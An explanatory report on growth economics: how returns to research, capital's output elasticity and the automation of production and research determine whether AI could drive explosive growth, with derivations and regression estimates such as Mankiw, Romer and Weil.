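# Returns to research and capital in growth regressions, and what they imply for explosive growth

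## Production functions, research effort and the meaning of explosive growth

Economic growth is the increase over time in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. Part of it comes from more inputs, chiefly labour and capital (machines, buildings, software), and part from better ways of using them. Charles Jones's *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021) starts from the fact that output per person in the United States has grown at a fairly stable 2% or so a year for 150 years. Some economists think artificial intelligence could make growth speed up, perhaps without limit. In their models, the outcome depends on a few numbers: how much output responds to capital and labour, how much discovery responds to research, how quickly discoveries become harder to make, and how well machines can substitute for people. Economists have estimated these numbers for decades by regression,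 which fits an equation to data, mostly for purposes unrelated to AI.

### Output, capital and labour

A production function is an equation that gives output for any amounts of the inputs. The most common one, the Cobb-Douglas function, is

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and α is a number between 0 and 1. The remaining term, A, is total factor productivity, the part of output that the measured amounts of capital and labour do not explain. Technology belongs in it, but so do better management and anything that statisticians failed to count.

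The exponent α is the output elasticity of capital, the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1% and everything else stays fixed. If α = 0.4, 10% more capital raises output by about 4%, since 1.1^0.4 is about 1.04. Ten per cent more labour, with its exponent of 0.6, adds about 6%, and 10% more of both adds exactly 10%. Economists call this proportional scaling constant returns to scale. The usual argument for it is replication, which *Draft for comment: Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, an essay for the website Roots of Progress, illustrates with a factory that makes 10,000 cars a year. An identical factory next door, staffed with an equivalent team, will make another 10,000.

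More capital without more labour runs into diminishing returns. With α = 0.4, going from one unit of capital to two raises output from 1 to 1.32, and a third unit raises it only to 1.55. Machines also wear out, so an economy that invests a fixed share of its output eventually spends all its investment on replacements. These limits matter because capital is an accumulable input, meaning that it grows when people reinvest output, while human labour today is not. Since about 1880, people in the richest countries have had fewer children as they became richer.

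Productivity is different because ideas are nonrival, which means one firm can use a design without making it less available to others. A second car factory needs its own machines and workers but can use the first factory's blueprints. Doubling capital and labour therefore doubles output without any new ideas, and doubling A as well quadruples it. Jones credits this insight to Paul Romer, and the models in which growth accelerates all draw on it in some way.

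The production function can also be used to measure A. It implies that output growth equals productivity growth, plus α times capital growth, plus (1 − α) times labour growth. If output and capital grow by 3% a year, labour grows by 1%, and α is 0.4, then capital accounts for 1.2 points of output growth and labour for 0.6, which leaves 1.2 for productivity. Robert Solow did this calculation for the United States from 1909 to 1949. Output per worker had more than doubled while capital per worker had risen by only about 30%, and Solow attributed 87.5% of the gain in output per worker to A. This result was awkward for economists, who had looked to capital as the source of growth, because Solow's model did not explain where A came from.

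### The research equation

The standard answer is that researchers produce it. In the form that Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, made standard, the equation is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) R^λ

The left side is the amount by which productivity rises per year. R is research effort, which economists measure by counting researchers or by dividing research spending by researchers' pay. (A full version has a constant in front to fix the units.) Dividing both sides by A makes the equation easier to read:

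growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

The parallelisation exponent, λ, is the percentage rise in the current pace of discovery when research effort rises by 1%. Doubling the number of researchers doubles that pace if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ = 0.5, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or race for the same patent.

The other exponent, β, measures diminishing returns to ideas. With β = 1, each doubling of productivity halves the growth rate that a given research effort can sustain, and with β = 2 it cuts that rate to a quarter. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, gives two reasons why β might be positive. Researchers may have already made the easy discoveries, or they may need ever longer training to reach the frontier of their field. An AI system that could absorb far more of the literature than a person might escape the second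 problem, but not the first. An estimate of β based on human researchers combines both effects, so it may not carry over well to AI systems.

Many papers write the exponent on A as φ, the spillover exponent, which equals 1 − β. The phrase "ideas are getting harder to find" can refer to percentage or absolute improvements, and the change of symbol obscures this ambiguity. When β is positive, a given research team achieves a smaller *percentage* improvement each year, but its absolute improvement may still grow. With φ = 0.5, for example, earlier discoveries help today's researchers, but not enough to keep the growth rate up. The absolute improvements also shrink only when φ is negative (β above 1).

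The ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, is the returns to research effort. Suppose that productivity and research effort both grow at steady rates, g_A and g_R. The growth rate of A is then constant, so R^λ / A^β must be constant as well. But R^λ grows at λ g_R a year and A^β at β g_A. The quotient holds still only if these two are equal, and so

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

If research effort grows by 4% a year, λ is 1 and β is 2, productivity grows by 2% a year in the long run. If productivity grew by 3% a year for a while, A^β would rise by 6% a year and R^λ by only 4%, so productivity growth would fall back towards 2%. So r is the long-run percentage growth in productivity for each 1% growth in research effort. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call dividing productivity growth by research effort growth the naive method of estimating r. This method needs very little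 data and is exact when growth is steady, but it can mislead when growth is not steady, particularly if λ is small.

The value of r also depends on how A enters the production function. Many studies attach A to labour alone and write output as K^α (AL)^(1−α). A then has the exponent 1 − α, so it has to grow faster to produce the same growth in output. With α = 0.4, an r of 0.5 in this form corresponds to an r of 0.3 in the form Y = A K^α L^(1−α).

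### Three families of growth theory

Most theories of growth amount to a choice of β and λ. If both are zero, productivity grows at a constant rate whatever researchers do. This is exogenous growth theory, in which the modeller sets the growth rate of technology from outside the model. It is still the standard approach to long-range projection. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reviewed a number of projections of world output to 2100 and found that most of them treated technology this way. Such models can extend a trend without explaining why it would continue.

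Romer's 1990 model sets β = 0 and λ = 1, so productivity growth is proportional to the number of researchers. A fixed research workforce can then sustain constant growth for ever, and doubling the workforce permanently doubles the growth rate. Jones objected in 1995 that the number of scientists and engineers doing research and development in the United States had risen from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987, with no comparable rise in growth.

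Jones's remedy was to let β be positive, which gives the semi-endogenous model. Growth still comes from research, but steady growth now requires a growing number of researchers. If researchers are a fixed share of a population that grows at rate n, productivity grows at r times n. Doubling the research workforce once eventually raises productivity by a factor of 2^r but does not change the long-run growth rate. If the workforce stops growing, productivity continues to rise, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

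The growth rate settles faster when β is larger. Jones (2021) takes an economy whose steady rate is 1% and starts it at 2%. Half of the gap closes in 14 years if β is 3, and in 203 years if β is 0.2. With lags that long, past growth can look quite different from long-run growth. By Jones's rough accounting, population growth supplied only about 0.3 points of the 2% annual growth in US output per person since 1950. Most of the rest came from changes that cannot go on indefinitely, such as longer schooling and a rising share of people in research.

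Economists later tried to keep β = 0 with models in which a larger population also makes more kinds of product, so that the number of researchers per product never rises. Jones (1998), in *Growth: With or Without Scale Effects?*, pointed out that this works only if the number of products grows exactly in proportion to population. If the number of products grows more slowly than population, growth accelerates again as in Romer's model. If it grows faster, long-run growth still depends on population.

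Davidson objects more generally that constant growth in these models nearly always depends on some parameter taking one exact value. In Romer's model, β must equal zero. With a fixed research workforce, growth accelerates if β is slightly below zero and fades if it is slightly above. The semi-endogenous model has a similar problem with population, which has to grow at a constant rate. Jones defends that assumption by arguing that people, like cells, reproduce in proportion to their number. But the United Nations expects population growth to slow markedly this century. Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that semi-endogenous models explain the recent era of steady growth, and concludes that they point to slower growth ahead unless something makes up for the shortfall in researchers. On this view, 150 years of steady growth is weak evidence that economies naturally grow at a steady rate.

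### Three meanings of "explosive"

In the loosest sense, growth is explosive when its rate keeps rising. Aghion and colleagues call growth a "Type I" explosion when its rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. Their example is an economy in which machines do all the work of producing goods, so that output is Y = AK, where K is capital. If people invest a share s of output and capital wears out at rate δ, output grows at g + sA − δ, where g is the growth rate of A. The growth rate rises with A but never becomes infinite.

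In the stricter sense, explosive growth means that output reaches infinity at a definite date, which Aghion and colleagues call a "Type II" explosion. A simple equation with this property is dA/dt = 0.02 A², where A is productivity, starting at 1, and time is in years. Productivity grows by 2% a year at first, but its growth rate rises in proportion to A. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5, the third 6.25, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. Such feedback can arise when research effort rises with productivity, for instance when machines do the research that improves machines, provided ideas do not become harder to find too quickly.

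Davidson uses "explosive growth" differently, to mean growth in world output above 30% a year, a benchmark set at ten times the recent rate. At 3% a year the world economy doubles every 20 to 30 years, as Davidson notes in a shorter summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). At 30% it doubles every two or three years. This definition includes an economy that grows at a constant 35% and excludes one whose growth accelerates from 2% to 4% over a century. In the 50-year example above, growth crosses 30% only in year 47.

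The date at which output becomes infinite is a property of the equation, not a forecast. No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so the equation must stop being a good description before that date, when an input it leaves out becomes scarce. Aghion and colleagues suggest possible examples, such as power generation. Computation has become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, whereas power stations have improved only modestly and face thermodynamic limits. If output needs both, the slower-improving one limits growth. The equation implies that growth will keep accelerating for as long as its assumptions hold, but it does not establish whether they will fail when growth reaches 5% a year or 500%.

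Work by David Roodman, also at Open Philanthropy, shows the danger of taking the date literally. He fitted a curve of this type to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. The curve fits well and reaches infinity in 2047, but it implies faster growth since 1960 than the world has had. Davidson attributes this shortfall to falling birth rates, which broke the feedback loop in which more output led to more people, and more people to more ideas. The debate about AI is largely about whether machines could restore that loop.

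### What a regression can recover

To estimate α, an economist takes logarithms of the production function, which turns it into a sum:

log Y = log A + α log K + (1 − α) log L

A regression takes figures for many firms, countries or years and finds the coefficients that bring the right side closest to the left on average, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared errors. The coefficient on log K is the estimate of α. A growth regression does the same with growth rates and estimates how much faster output grew where capital, labour or research grew faster. The research equation can be estimated in a similar way, since the logarithm of productivity's growth rate equals λ log R − β log A plus a constant. However, measured productivity sometimes falls, as it did in the United States between 1976 and 1983, and a negative growth rate has no logarithm.

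A coefficient alone shows only an association. Firms with good managers may both produce more and buy more machines. If a regression has no measure of management, its coefficient on machines will then include some of the effect of good management.

It is also hard to separate the effects of inputs that grow together. If capital and labour both grow by 3% a year and productivity is constant, output grows by 3% whether α is 0.2 or 0.8, so α cannot be estimated from such data, however much there is. To separate the two effects, an economist needs periods or places in which one input changed and the other did not. Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb for less extreme cases, in which a correlation of ρ between two inputs multiplies the effective sample size by 1 − ρ². In a widely used set of US figures, the logarithms of productivity and research effort have a correlation of 0.974. For distinguishing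 λ from β, 67 years of these data are therefore about as useful as three years of data in which the two are uncorrelated.

This problem does not affect the ratio r, which can be determined from the two growth rates alone. But r is not enough to answer some questions about AI. An economy with λ = 1 and β = 2 and another with λ = 0.1 and β = 0.2 both have an r of 0.5, and in both, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by 41%. However, the pace of discovery immediately doubles in the first economy and rises by 7% in the second, where the productivity gain takes far longer to arrive. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the theory, describes the extreme case in which both exponents are effectively zero because research consists of experiments that must be done one after another. Productivity growth then has a ceiling that even an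 unlimited supply of machine researchers could not raise.

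## The conditions under which growth accelerates without bound

As long as β is positive, whether growth explodes in the strict sense depends on λ and β only through their ratio, r.

The derivations all use an equation in which the growth rate of some quantity X is proportional to X^ε. If ε is zero, X grows at a constant rate. If ε is negative, growth slows as X rises, and if ε is positive, growth speeds up, however small ε is. A formula in Aghion and colleagues implies that when ε is positive, X becomes infinite after 1/(gε) years, where g is its current growth rate. If g is 2%, this takes 50 years when ε is 1, as in the earlier example, and 500 years when ε is 0.1. Deriving a threshold therefore means finding ε and working out when it is positive.

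### Capital alone

Take an economy in which productivity and the number of workers never change and people invest a constant share of output. If c stands for all the constants and δ for the rate at which capital wears out, then

growth rate of K = c K^(α−1) − δ

Here ε is α − 1. With α = 0.4, each doubling of capital cuts the first term by about a third, and growth stops once that term falls to δ. Capital accumulation alone can make growth explosive only if α exceeds 1, meaning that doubling capital more than doubles output with no extra workers. Constant returns to scale rule this out, because the exponent on labour would have to be negative. Even with α above 1, an economy that started with too little capital would shrink, because it would lose capital faster than it built it.

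With constant returns, α can be at most 1, which it reaches when machines do all the work. This is the "Type I" case of the first section, in which output stays finite at every date. A strict explosion, in which output becomes infinite by a finite date, requires higher output to raise productivity.

### Capital and research

Research provides that feedback, since laboratories use instruments and computers as well as people. Let γ be capital's share in research, the percentage by which research effort rises when researchers have 1% more capital. If the number of people is constant, research effort is proportional to K^γ, and the research equation becomes

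growth rate of A = K^(λγ) / A^β

apart from a constant. Trammell and Korinek find ε with a shortcut, which is to assume that capital stays proportional to output. Since output is proportional to A K^α, capital is then proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). With α = 0.4, a 1% rise in productivity eventually brings 1.67% more capital, because the extra output pays for machines, which produce more output, which pays for more machines. Putting this into the research equation gives

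growth rate of A ∝ A^(λγ/(1−α) − β)

The exponent is positive when λγ/(1−α) exceeds β, and since r = λ/β, this is the same as

rγ > 1 − α

Capital's share in research, multiplied by the returns to research effort, must exceed labour's share in production.

The condition depends on a feedback loop between productivity, capital and research. A 1 per cent rise in productivity raises capital by 1/(1−α) per cent. The extra capital raises research effort by γ/(1−α) per cent, which in the long run raises productivity by a further rγ/(1−α) per cent. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, calls rγ/(1−α) the loop gain. If it is above 1, each trip round the loop raises productivity by more than the one before.

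Illustrative values for today's economy are r = 0.32, from an estimate for the whole US economy; 1 − α = 0.6, which is close to labour's share of national income; and γ = 0.1. With these values, rγ is 0.032, and dividing it by 1 − α gives a loop gain of about 0.05. A 1% improvement in productivity therefore leads to a further 0.053%, then 0.003%, and so on, for a total of about 1.056%. Errors in r hardly matter, because with γ at 0.1, r would have to exceed 6 for the loop gain to pass the threshold of 1.

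The speed of an explosion does depend on β. The exponent on A in the last equation is β × (loop gain − 1). If the loop gain is 2 and productivity is growing at 1% a year, productivity becomes infinite in 50 years with β = 2 and in 500 years with β = 0.2. Both figures are too low because the shortcut ignores how capital lags behind output when growth accelerates.

Whether the lag could also move the threshold is a harder question, and the first published answer contained a mistake. Aghion and colleagues gave a proof that growth explodes when the loop gain exceeds 1, but its last step was wrong. Philip Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof. Jones suspected that a simpler one existed and in December 2025 put the problem to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, whose answer makes up most of the 2026 note. The proof replaces capital and productivity by k = K^(1−α) and a = A^β. Without depreciation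 and constants, the equations become

dk/dt = a^n, with n = 1/β

da/dt = k^m, with m = λγ/(1−α)

Each variable now depends only on the other, and the product mn is the loop gain. Combining the two equations shows that da/dt eventually exceeds a constant times a^η, where η = (mn + m)/(m + 1). The exponent η is above 1 exactly when mn is above 1, in which case a reaches infinity in finite time. The lag therefore slows the explosion but does not change the condition for it.

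Depreciation does not change the condition either. It subtracts a term proportional to k from the first equation, and the note argues, in a remark rather than a full proof, that investment eventually dwarfs this term. The reason is easy to see if depreciation is so heavy that capital never rises above the level at which investment only replaces worn-out machines. That level is proportional to (A/δ)^(1/(1−α)). If δ doubles, the economy has less capital at every level of productivity and the explosion comes later. But capital still rises with productivity to the power 1/(1−α), as it did in the shortcut, so the threshold is the same. Depreciation could stop growth in the economy with capital alone because productivity there never improved.

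### Automating production and research

Aghion and colleagues treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began at least 200 years ago, and they build on a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira. In that model, production requires many tasks, and a person does each one until it is automated and a machine takes over. If people and machines go where they are most useful, total output again takes the form A K^α L^(1−α), but α is now the share of tasks that machines do, so automation raises it. With productivity growing at rate g, income per person grows at g/(1−α) in the long run. If g is 1.2%, raising α from 0.4 to 0.7 doubles growth from 2% to 4%.

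The same reasoning applies to research, where automation raises γ. Let f_Y be the automation share in production, meaning the fraction of the tasks people do now that machines take over, and let f_A be the equivalent in research. Labour's share in production falls from 1 − α to (1 − α)(1 − f_Y), and capital's share in research rises from γ to γ + f_A(1 − γ). Growth explodes if

r [γ + f_A(1 − γ)] > (1 − α)(1 − f_Y)

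With the same illustrative values, this gives:

| Tasks that machines take over | Left side | Right side | Explosive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (today's economy) | 0.032 | 0.60 | No |
| All of research, none of production | 0.32 | 0.60 | No |
| 90% of production, none of research | 0.032 | 0.06 | No |
| Half of each | 0.176 | 0.30 | No |
| 70% of each | 0.234 | 0.18 | Yes |
| All of research, half of production | 0.32 | 0.30 | Yes |

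Fully automating research would not by itself make growth accelerate without bound, because people would still do 60% of production and their number does not rise with output. If population grows by 1% a year, these values imply that full automation of research would raise long-run growth in income per person from 0.56% to 1.14% a year. The surge in growth during the transition could also be large. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That stock of chips had been doubling about every ten months.

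When automation advances equally in both sectors and γ is zero, growth explodes once f exceeds (1−α)/(1−α+r), which is 65%. (With γ at 0.1, the threshold is 64%.) The threshold changes less than proportionally with r. Halving r to 0.16 raises it to 79%, and doubling r to 0.64 lowers it to 48%. These percentages weight each task by its share of costs, so 65% of production means tasks that account for 65% of the wage bill, which could be many more or many fewer than 65% of all tasks.

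Aghion and colleagues stress that an explosion does not require full automation. In their example, α, β and λγ (capital's exponent in the research equation) all equal one half. The loop gain is then 2, even though people still do half the tasks in production.

They also show that fully automated research produces an explosion when people make all the goods, so that Y = AL. This result differs from the second row of the table because of an assumption about ideas. With no capital in production, α is zero and the condition for an explosion is r > 1. They set λ to 1 and assume that the spillover exponent φ is positive, so β is below 1 and r is above 1. If r is 0.32 and λ is 1, β is about 3.1 and there is no explosion. They acknowledge this weakness and note that much of the evidence points towards low values of φ.

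A more basic reason to doubt Zeira's model is that it implies two centuries of automation should have raised both the growth rate and capital's share of income, yet both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues can reproduce that stability by assuming that tasks substitute poorly for one another. Under that assumption, growth explodes only if machines do every task. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Growth settles at a steady rate, and capital's share levels off at about a third even as the automated share of tasks approaches 100%. If research is automated in the same way, a fixed number of researchers concentrate on ever fewer tasks, which has the same effect on discovery as a growing number of researchers.

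They also object that automation could weaken firms' incentive to pay for research. A firm pays for research because a successful invention earns profits until a better one displaces it. Suppose each invention requires one step that machines can do and another that needs people. The faster machines complete their step, the sooner the next invention arrives and the less a firm earns from paying for the human step. In the limit, that return falls to zero and innovation tapers off. This would not stop research that governments or charities fund, and it does not apply if machines can do both steps at negligible cost.

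### A factor that investment cannot increase

Even if machines did every task, production would still need land and other natural resources. Let W be this fixed factor and s its share of income (the first section used s for the investment share). Capital has taken over labour's role, so

Y = A K^(1−s) W^s

Machines also do all the research, so γ is 1. The fixed factor now holds back production as labour did before, and s replaces 1 − α in the condition. Growth explodes if

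r > s

With r at 0.32 and a fixed factor that earns 10% of income, the loop gain is 3.2. If research also needs the fixed factor, with the same 10% share, the 0.32 falls only to 0.288, still well above the 0.10 required for growth to accelerate. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the same condition as r plus the returns to accumulable inputs exceeding 1, so at r = 0.32 those returns must exceed 0.68. The argument for an explosion therefore holds without exact replication, as long as doubling every machine multiplies output by slightly more than 1.6.

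The fixed factor can include human labour. Trammell and Korinek list work that customers may always want people to do, such as childcare, sport and religious services. If such work earned 15% of income and natural resources another 5%, s would be 0.2, still below 0.32.

Natural resources currently earn less than 5% of income, according to the figure Trammell and Korinek cite, and humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth. But if resources are hard to replace, their share of income will rise as machines multiply. Growth would then keep accelerating until the resource share s reached r, which at these values would require s to rise more than sixfold.

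Growth can also be very fast without exploding. Suppose productivity grows by 1% a year whatever researchers do. In a fully automated economy with a fixed factor, long-run output growth equals productivity growth divided by s, the fixed factor's share. If s is 5%, output grows by 20% a year for ever. With capital's share at a third, as in today's economy, the same calculation gives 1.5%.

### Software that improves itself

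The explosions so far need new machines, which take time to build. Self-improving software might not. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software and that the stock of computers, C, never changes. Let A now stand for the efficiency of the software. Doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is A × C, and

growth rate of A = (AC)^λ / A^β ∝ A^(λ−β)

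Growth explodes if λ exceeds β, which means r > 1. The shares of capital and labour in production no longer appear in this condition, because nothing in this loop depends on output. Here r describes software research alone, and its value may differ greatly from 0.32.

Growth slows only gradually as r falls below this threshold. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling of efficiency takes 7% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many fit into 15 years. If λ is instead 0.4, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 7% longer than the last. Growth then doesn't explode, but ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take 14 years, compared with 7.5 years in the explosive case. Limits to computation might well intervene before the two paths diverged much further.

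Trammell and Korinek raise the possibility that AI research also needs information that only real economic activity generates, such as how people do their jobs. A fixed stock of computers could not produce this information, so progress would then depend on output growth as well as software efficiency.

Explosive growth in software may not lead to explosive growth in output. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI whose cognitive ability becomes infinite in finite time while physical tasks remain essential to production. The direct effect on output may be modest because the physical tasks limit it. Output explodes if the AI can also speed up innovation in physical tasks without limit, but not if physical productivity has a ceiling. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to several research sectors that improve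 one another's productivity.

### When population rose with output

For most of history the accumulable input was people. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model of this with land as the fixed factor and labour in place of machines:

Y = A L^(1−s) W^s

The model follows Malthus in assuming that population rises when income per person is above subsistence and falls when it is below. Better technology therefore leads to more people at the same income, and L is proportional to A^(1/s). More people also have more ideas. In the simplest version, β is 0 and λ is 1, so the growth rate of productivity is proportional to population. The growth rate of population is then proportional to population too, which gives an explosion like that of dA/dt = 0.02 A² in the first section.

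Kremer also considers a more general research equation. In this report's notation, with λ = 1, it makes the growth rate of population proportional to L^(1−sβ). The exponent is positive when r exceeds s, the same condition as in the fully automated economy. If β is 1 and land's share is a third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate of that share, the growth rate is proportional to L^0.67. If capital is also treated as an accumulable input and land's share is only 10%, the growth rate is proportional to L^0.9.

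Kremer compared these predictions with population estimates going back to 1,000,000 BC. Between 10,000 BC and 1900, population rose from 4 million to 1.6 billion, about 400-fold, and its growth rate rose from 0.0045% to 0.83% a year, about 185-fold. These figures imply an exponent of roughly 0.87. With r at 0.32, the model gives an exponent of 0.69 if land's share is 10%, but slightly less than zero if it is a third. So the past acceleration is compatible with an r of 0.32 only if land's share was smaller than Kremer's generous estimate, or if something else sped up discovery, such as better institutions or a rising share of people with the time to invent.

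The prehistoric figures are rough, and wars and plagues interrupt the pattern. World population did not grow between 1200 and 1300, the century of the Mongol invasions, and it fell in the century of the Black Death. Kremer's second test relies less on the long time series. Among societies that had no technological contact with each other, those with larger initial populations later grew faster in both technology and population. This is what the theory predicts, though few such societies exist.

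Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses output instead of population and contrasts his analysis with a conventional forecast that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less this century, as population growth slows and more countries approach the technological frontier. His model is a stochastic differential equation in which random shocks to output also change its later growth, so it gives a range of possible outcomes at each date. Roodman reports that most of the historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the predicted ranges. This is a close fit, but only about a fifth of the observations should land in that band if the model described the shocks correctly, so the ranges appear to be too wide.

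The fitted model implies that an explosion is almost certain, with a median date of 2047. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a forum essay by one of Roodman's colleagues, adds that the model gives a 50% chance of growth reaching 30% a year by 2043. But the model's only variable is world output, so it does not account for the fall in birth rates. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), an essay for Open Philanthropy, describes how better ways of growing wheat or raising sheep once led to more people, with little gain in living standards.

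Kremer's model offers an explanation of why the acceleration ended. Population takes time to adjust, so when technology improves faster, income rises above subsistence before enough children are born to bring it back down. If people with high incomes choose smaller families, population growth eventually declines. On this account, the acceleration ended because it made people rich enough that extra output no longer led to a larger population. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s. It was 1.8% in the 1980s, but would have reached about 3.5% by 1990 if it had stayed proportional to population.

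This demographic transition changed both sides of the condition for an explosion. While population grew with output, labour could accumulate in both production and research, so r had to exceed only land's share. It did, with r at 0.32 and land's share at 10%. Once population stopped responding to output, labour became a fixed factor. The right side rose to labour's share of about 0.6 (more, counting land), and the left side fell to rγ, or 0.032, because only the capital in research still grew with output. The forum essay points out that models with diminishing returns to ideas can therefore explain both the long acceleration and its absence since 1880. Erdil and Besiroglu also regard this as evidence for such models, but they give some weight to theories in which institutions, rather than population size, were the fundamental cause of growth. If those theories are right, adding machine workers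 might raise growth less than past population increases appear to have.

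## How much output responds to capital and labour

The exponent on capital, α, appears in most of the conditions for an explosion because labour's elasticity, 1 − α, sets the threshold that feedback from research has to exceed. Economists estimate α either from capital's and labour's shares of income or by comparing countries and years with different amounts of capital. Estimates from income data are usually between a third and a half. Some cross-country comparisons have produced estimates close to 1, which would put even today's economy near the threshold.

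### Estimates from income shares

A firm in a competitive market hires until one more worker adds only as much revenue as the worker costs. In the Cobb-Douglas function, an extra worker adds (1 − α)Y/L to output. If the wage equals that amount, all L workers earn (1 − α)Y, so labour's share of income equals its output elasticity, 1 − α. With constant returns to scale, the remaining share of income equals α, the output elasticity of capital.

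*Productivity and Costs* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) defines the labour share as the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation. *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (The Tribune, 2026) reports the bureau's preliminary figure for nonfarm businesses in that quarter as 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. (The bureau first put the previous quarter at 52.9%, and presumably revised it upwards.) Taken at face value, a labour share of 53.0% implies that α is 0.47.

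The earlier value of 0.6 for labour is closer to its share of national income, which excludes depreciation. If a tenth of output goes on replacing worn-out capital, labour's 53% of output is 59% of what remains. The production function describes output before that deduction, so 53% is the better match in principle. But the 53% covers only nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76% of GDP. It leaves out government, non-profit institutions and owner-occupied housing.

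Market power makes α look too high. If firms charge 10% more than their costs, workers who receive 53% of revenue receive 58% of costs. With constant returns, the elasticity of output with respect to labour equals labour's share of costs, so α is 0.42, not 0.47. With a 20% markup, it is 0.36. The higher figure counts pure profit as income from capital, but that profit would not grow if firms bought more machines. α also looks too high when employers can hold wages down because workers have few alternatives.

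Self-employment can bias the measured labour share in either direction. A shopkeeper's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the shop, and nobody records the split. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that proprietors earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector. If proprietors work a tenth of all hours, this assumption accounts for 5.3 points of the 53% labour share. The true share is about 50% if their work is worth half as much per hour as employees' work, and above 53% if many of them are highly paid professionals.

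Estimates of α can be too low if they leave out intangible capital, such as in-house software, designs and ways of organising work. Suppose a firm with a measured output of 100 pays its workers 53, including 5 to staff who are developing a new production process. Labour's measured share is 53%. If statisticians treat the 5 as a running cost, they miss an investment worth 5. Counting it raises output to 105 and lowers labour's share to 50.5%. High profits may therefore come from market power, in which case the estimate of α should be lower, or from uncounted capital, in which case it should be higher.

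Land is a further complication because, as Erdil and colleagues describe, capital is usually assigned all the income that labour does not receive. That includes income from land and minerals, even though investment cannot increase the supply of either.

None of these corrections would bring α close to 1. That would require capital to produce benefits its owners are not paid for. Baily (1990) notes that capital's share of income understates the elasticity of output with respect to capital in models where one firm's investment raises other firms' productivity. Such spillovers do not show up in income data, but they might in comparisons of whole economies.

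### Estimates from differences between countries

The best-known comparison is by Mankiw, Romer and Weil (1992), in *A Contribution to the Empirics of Economic Growth*. (This is David Romer, not Paul.) They asked whether Solow's model could explain why some countries are richer than others. Let i be the share of output that a country invests, n the growth rate of its workforce, g the growth rate of output per worker and δ the rate at which capital wears out. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, at n + g, so investment of iY has to equal (n + g + δ)K. The ratio of capital to output is then i/(n + g + δ), and putting this into the production function gives

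log(Y/L) = constant + [α/(1−α)] × [log i − log(n + g + δ)]

When α is one third, α/(1−α) is 0.5, so a country that invests 22% of its output instead of 20% should eventually be about 5% richer. A country whose workforce grows faster should be poorer, because the same investment has to equip more people.

Mankiw and colleagues used data from 1960 to 1985. Their largest sample has 98 countries and leaves out the main oil producers. A sample of 75 also excludes countries with very small populations or very poor statistics, and a third has 22 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Among the 75, the coefficient on investment was 1.31 and the coefficient on n + g + δ was −2.01. The model predicts 0.5 and −0.5 if α is a third. When they forced the two coefficients to be equal and opposite, the implied α was 0.59, with a standard error of 0.02. The equation explained 59% of the variation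 in income, but only 28% when they fixed α at a third.

They concluded that the model lacked human capital, the skills that people acquire through education and training. The extended production function is

Y = A K^α H^(α_H) L^(1−α−α_H)

where H is human capital and α_H is its elasticity. (Their own symbol for α_H is β.) A country that invests more in machines becomes richer, and if it spends a constant share of its income on education, it also ends up with more human capital. A regression that ignores education therefore credits machines with both effects. If α and α_H are both a third, such a regression should produce coefficients of 1 and −2, not far from the actual 1.31 and −2.01.

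To measure investment in human capital, Mankiw and colleagues used the percentage of the working-age population in secondary school. Adding it to the regression gave these elasticities, with standard errors in brackets:

| Sample | Physical capital (α) | Human capital (α_H) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 countries | 0.31 (0.04) | 0.28 (0.03) | 0.59 |
| 75 countries | 0.29 (0.05) | 0.30 (0.04) | 0.59 |
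| 22 OECD countries | 0.14 (0.15) | 0.37 (0.12) | 0.51 |

In the two larger samples, the equation explained nearly 80% of the variation in income. For the 75 countries, the combined elasticity is 0.59, the same as the simpler regression gave for physical capital alone, but half of it now belongs to human capital. This split depends on a rough measure of schooling that ignores primary schools, universities and the number of teachers. Countries that invested more in physical capital also tended to have more pupils in secondary school (the correlation among the 75 is 0.59), so an error in measuring education would also affect the estimate of α.

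The speed at which countries approach their long-run income gives a separate estimate of the combined elasticity. In the model, the gap closes at (1 − α − α_H)(n + g + δ) a year. If n + g + δ is 6%, half of the gap closes in about 17 years if physical capital is the only kind and has an elasticity of a third, and in about 35 years if human capital also has an elasticity of a third. Mankiw and colleagues estimated rates of 1.4% to 2.0% a year in the three samples, after allowing for differences in investment, schooling and population growth. With n + g + δ at 6%, those rates imply a combined elasticity between 0.66 and 0.77. These elasticities are probably too high, because lasting differences in productivity between countries make the gap appear to close more slowly than it does.

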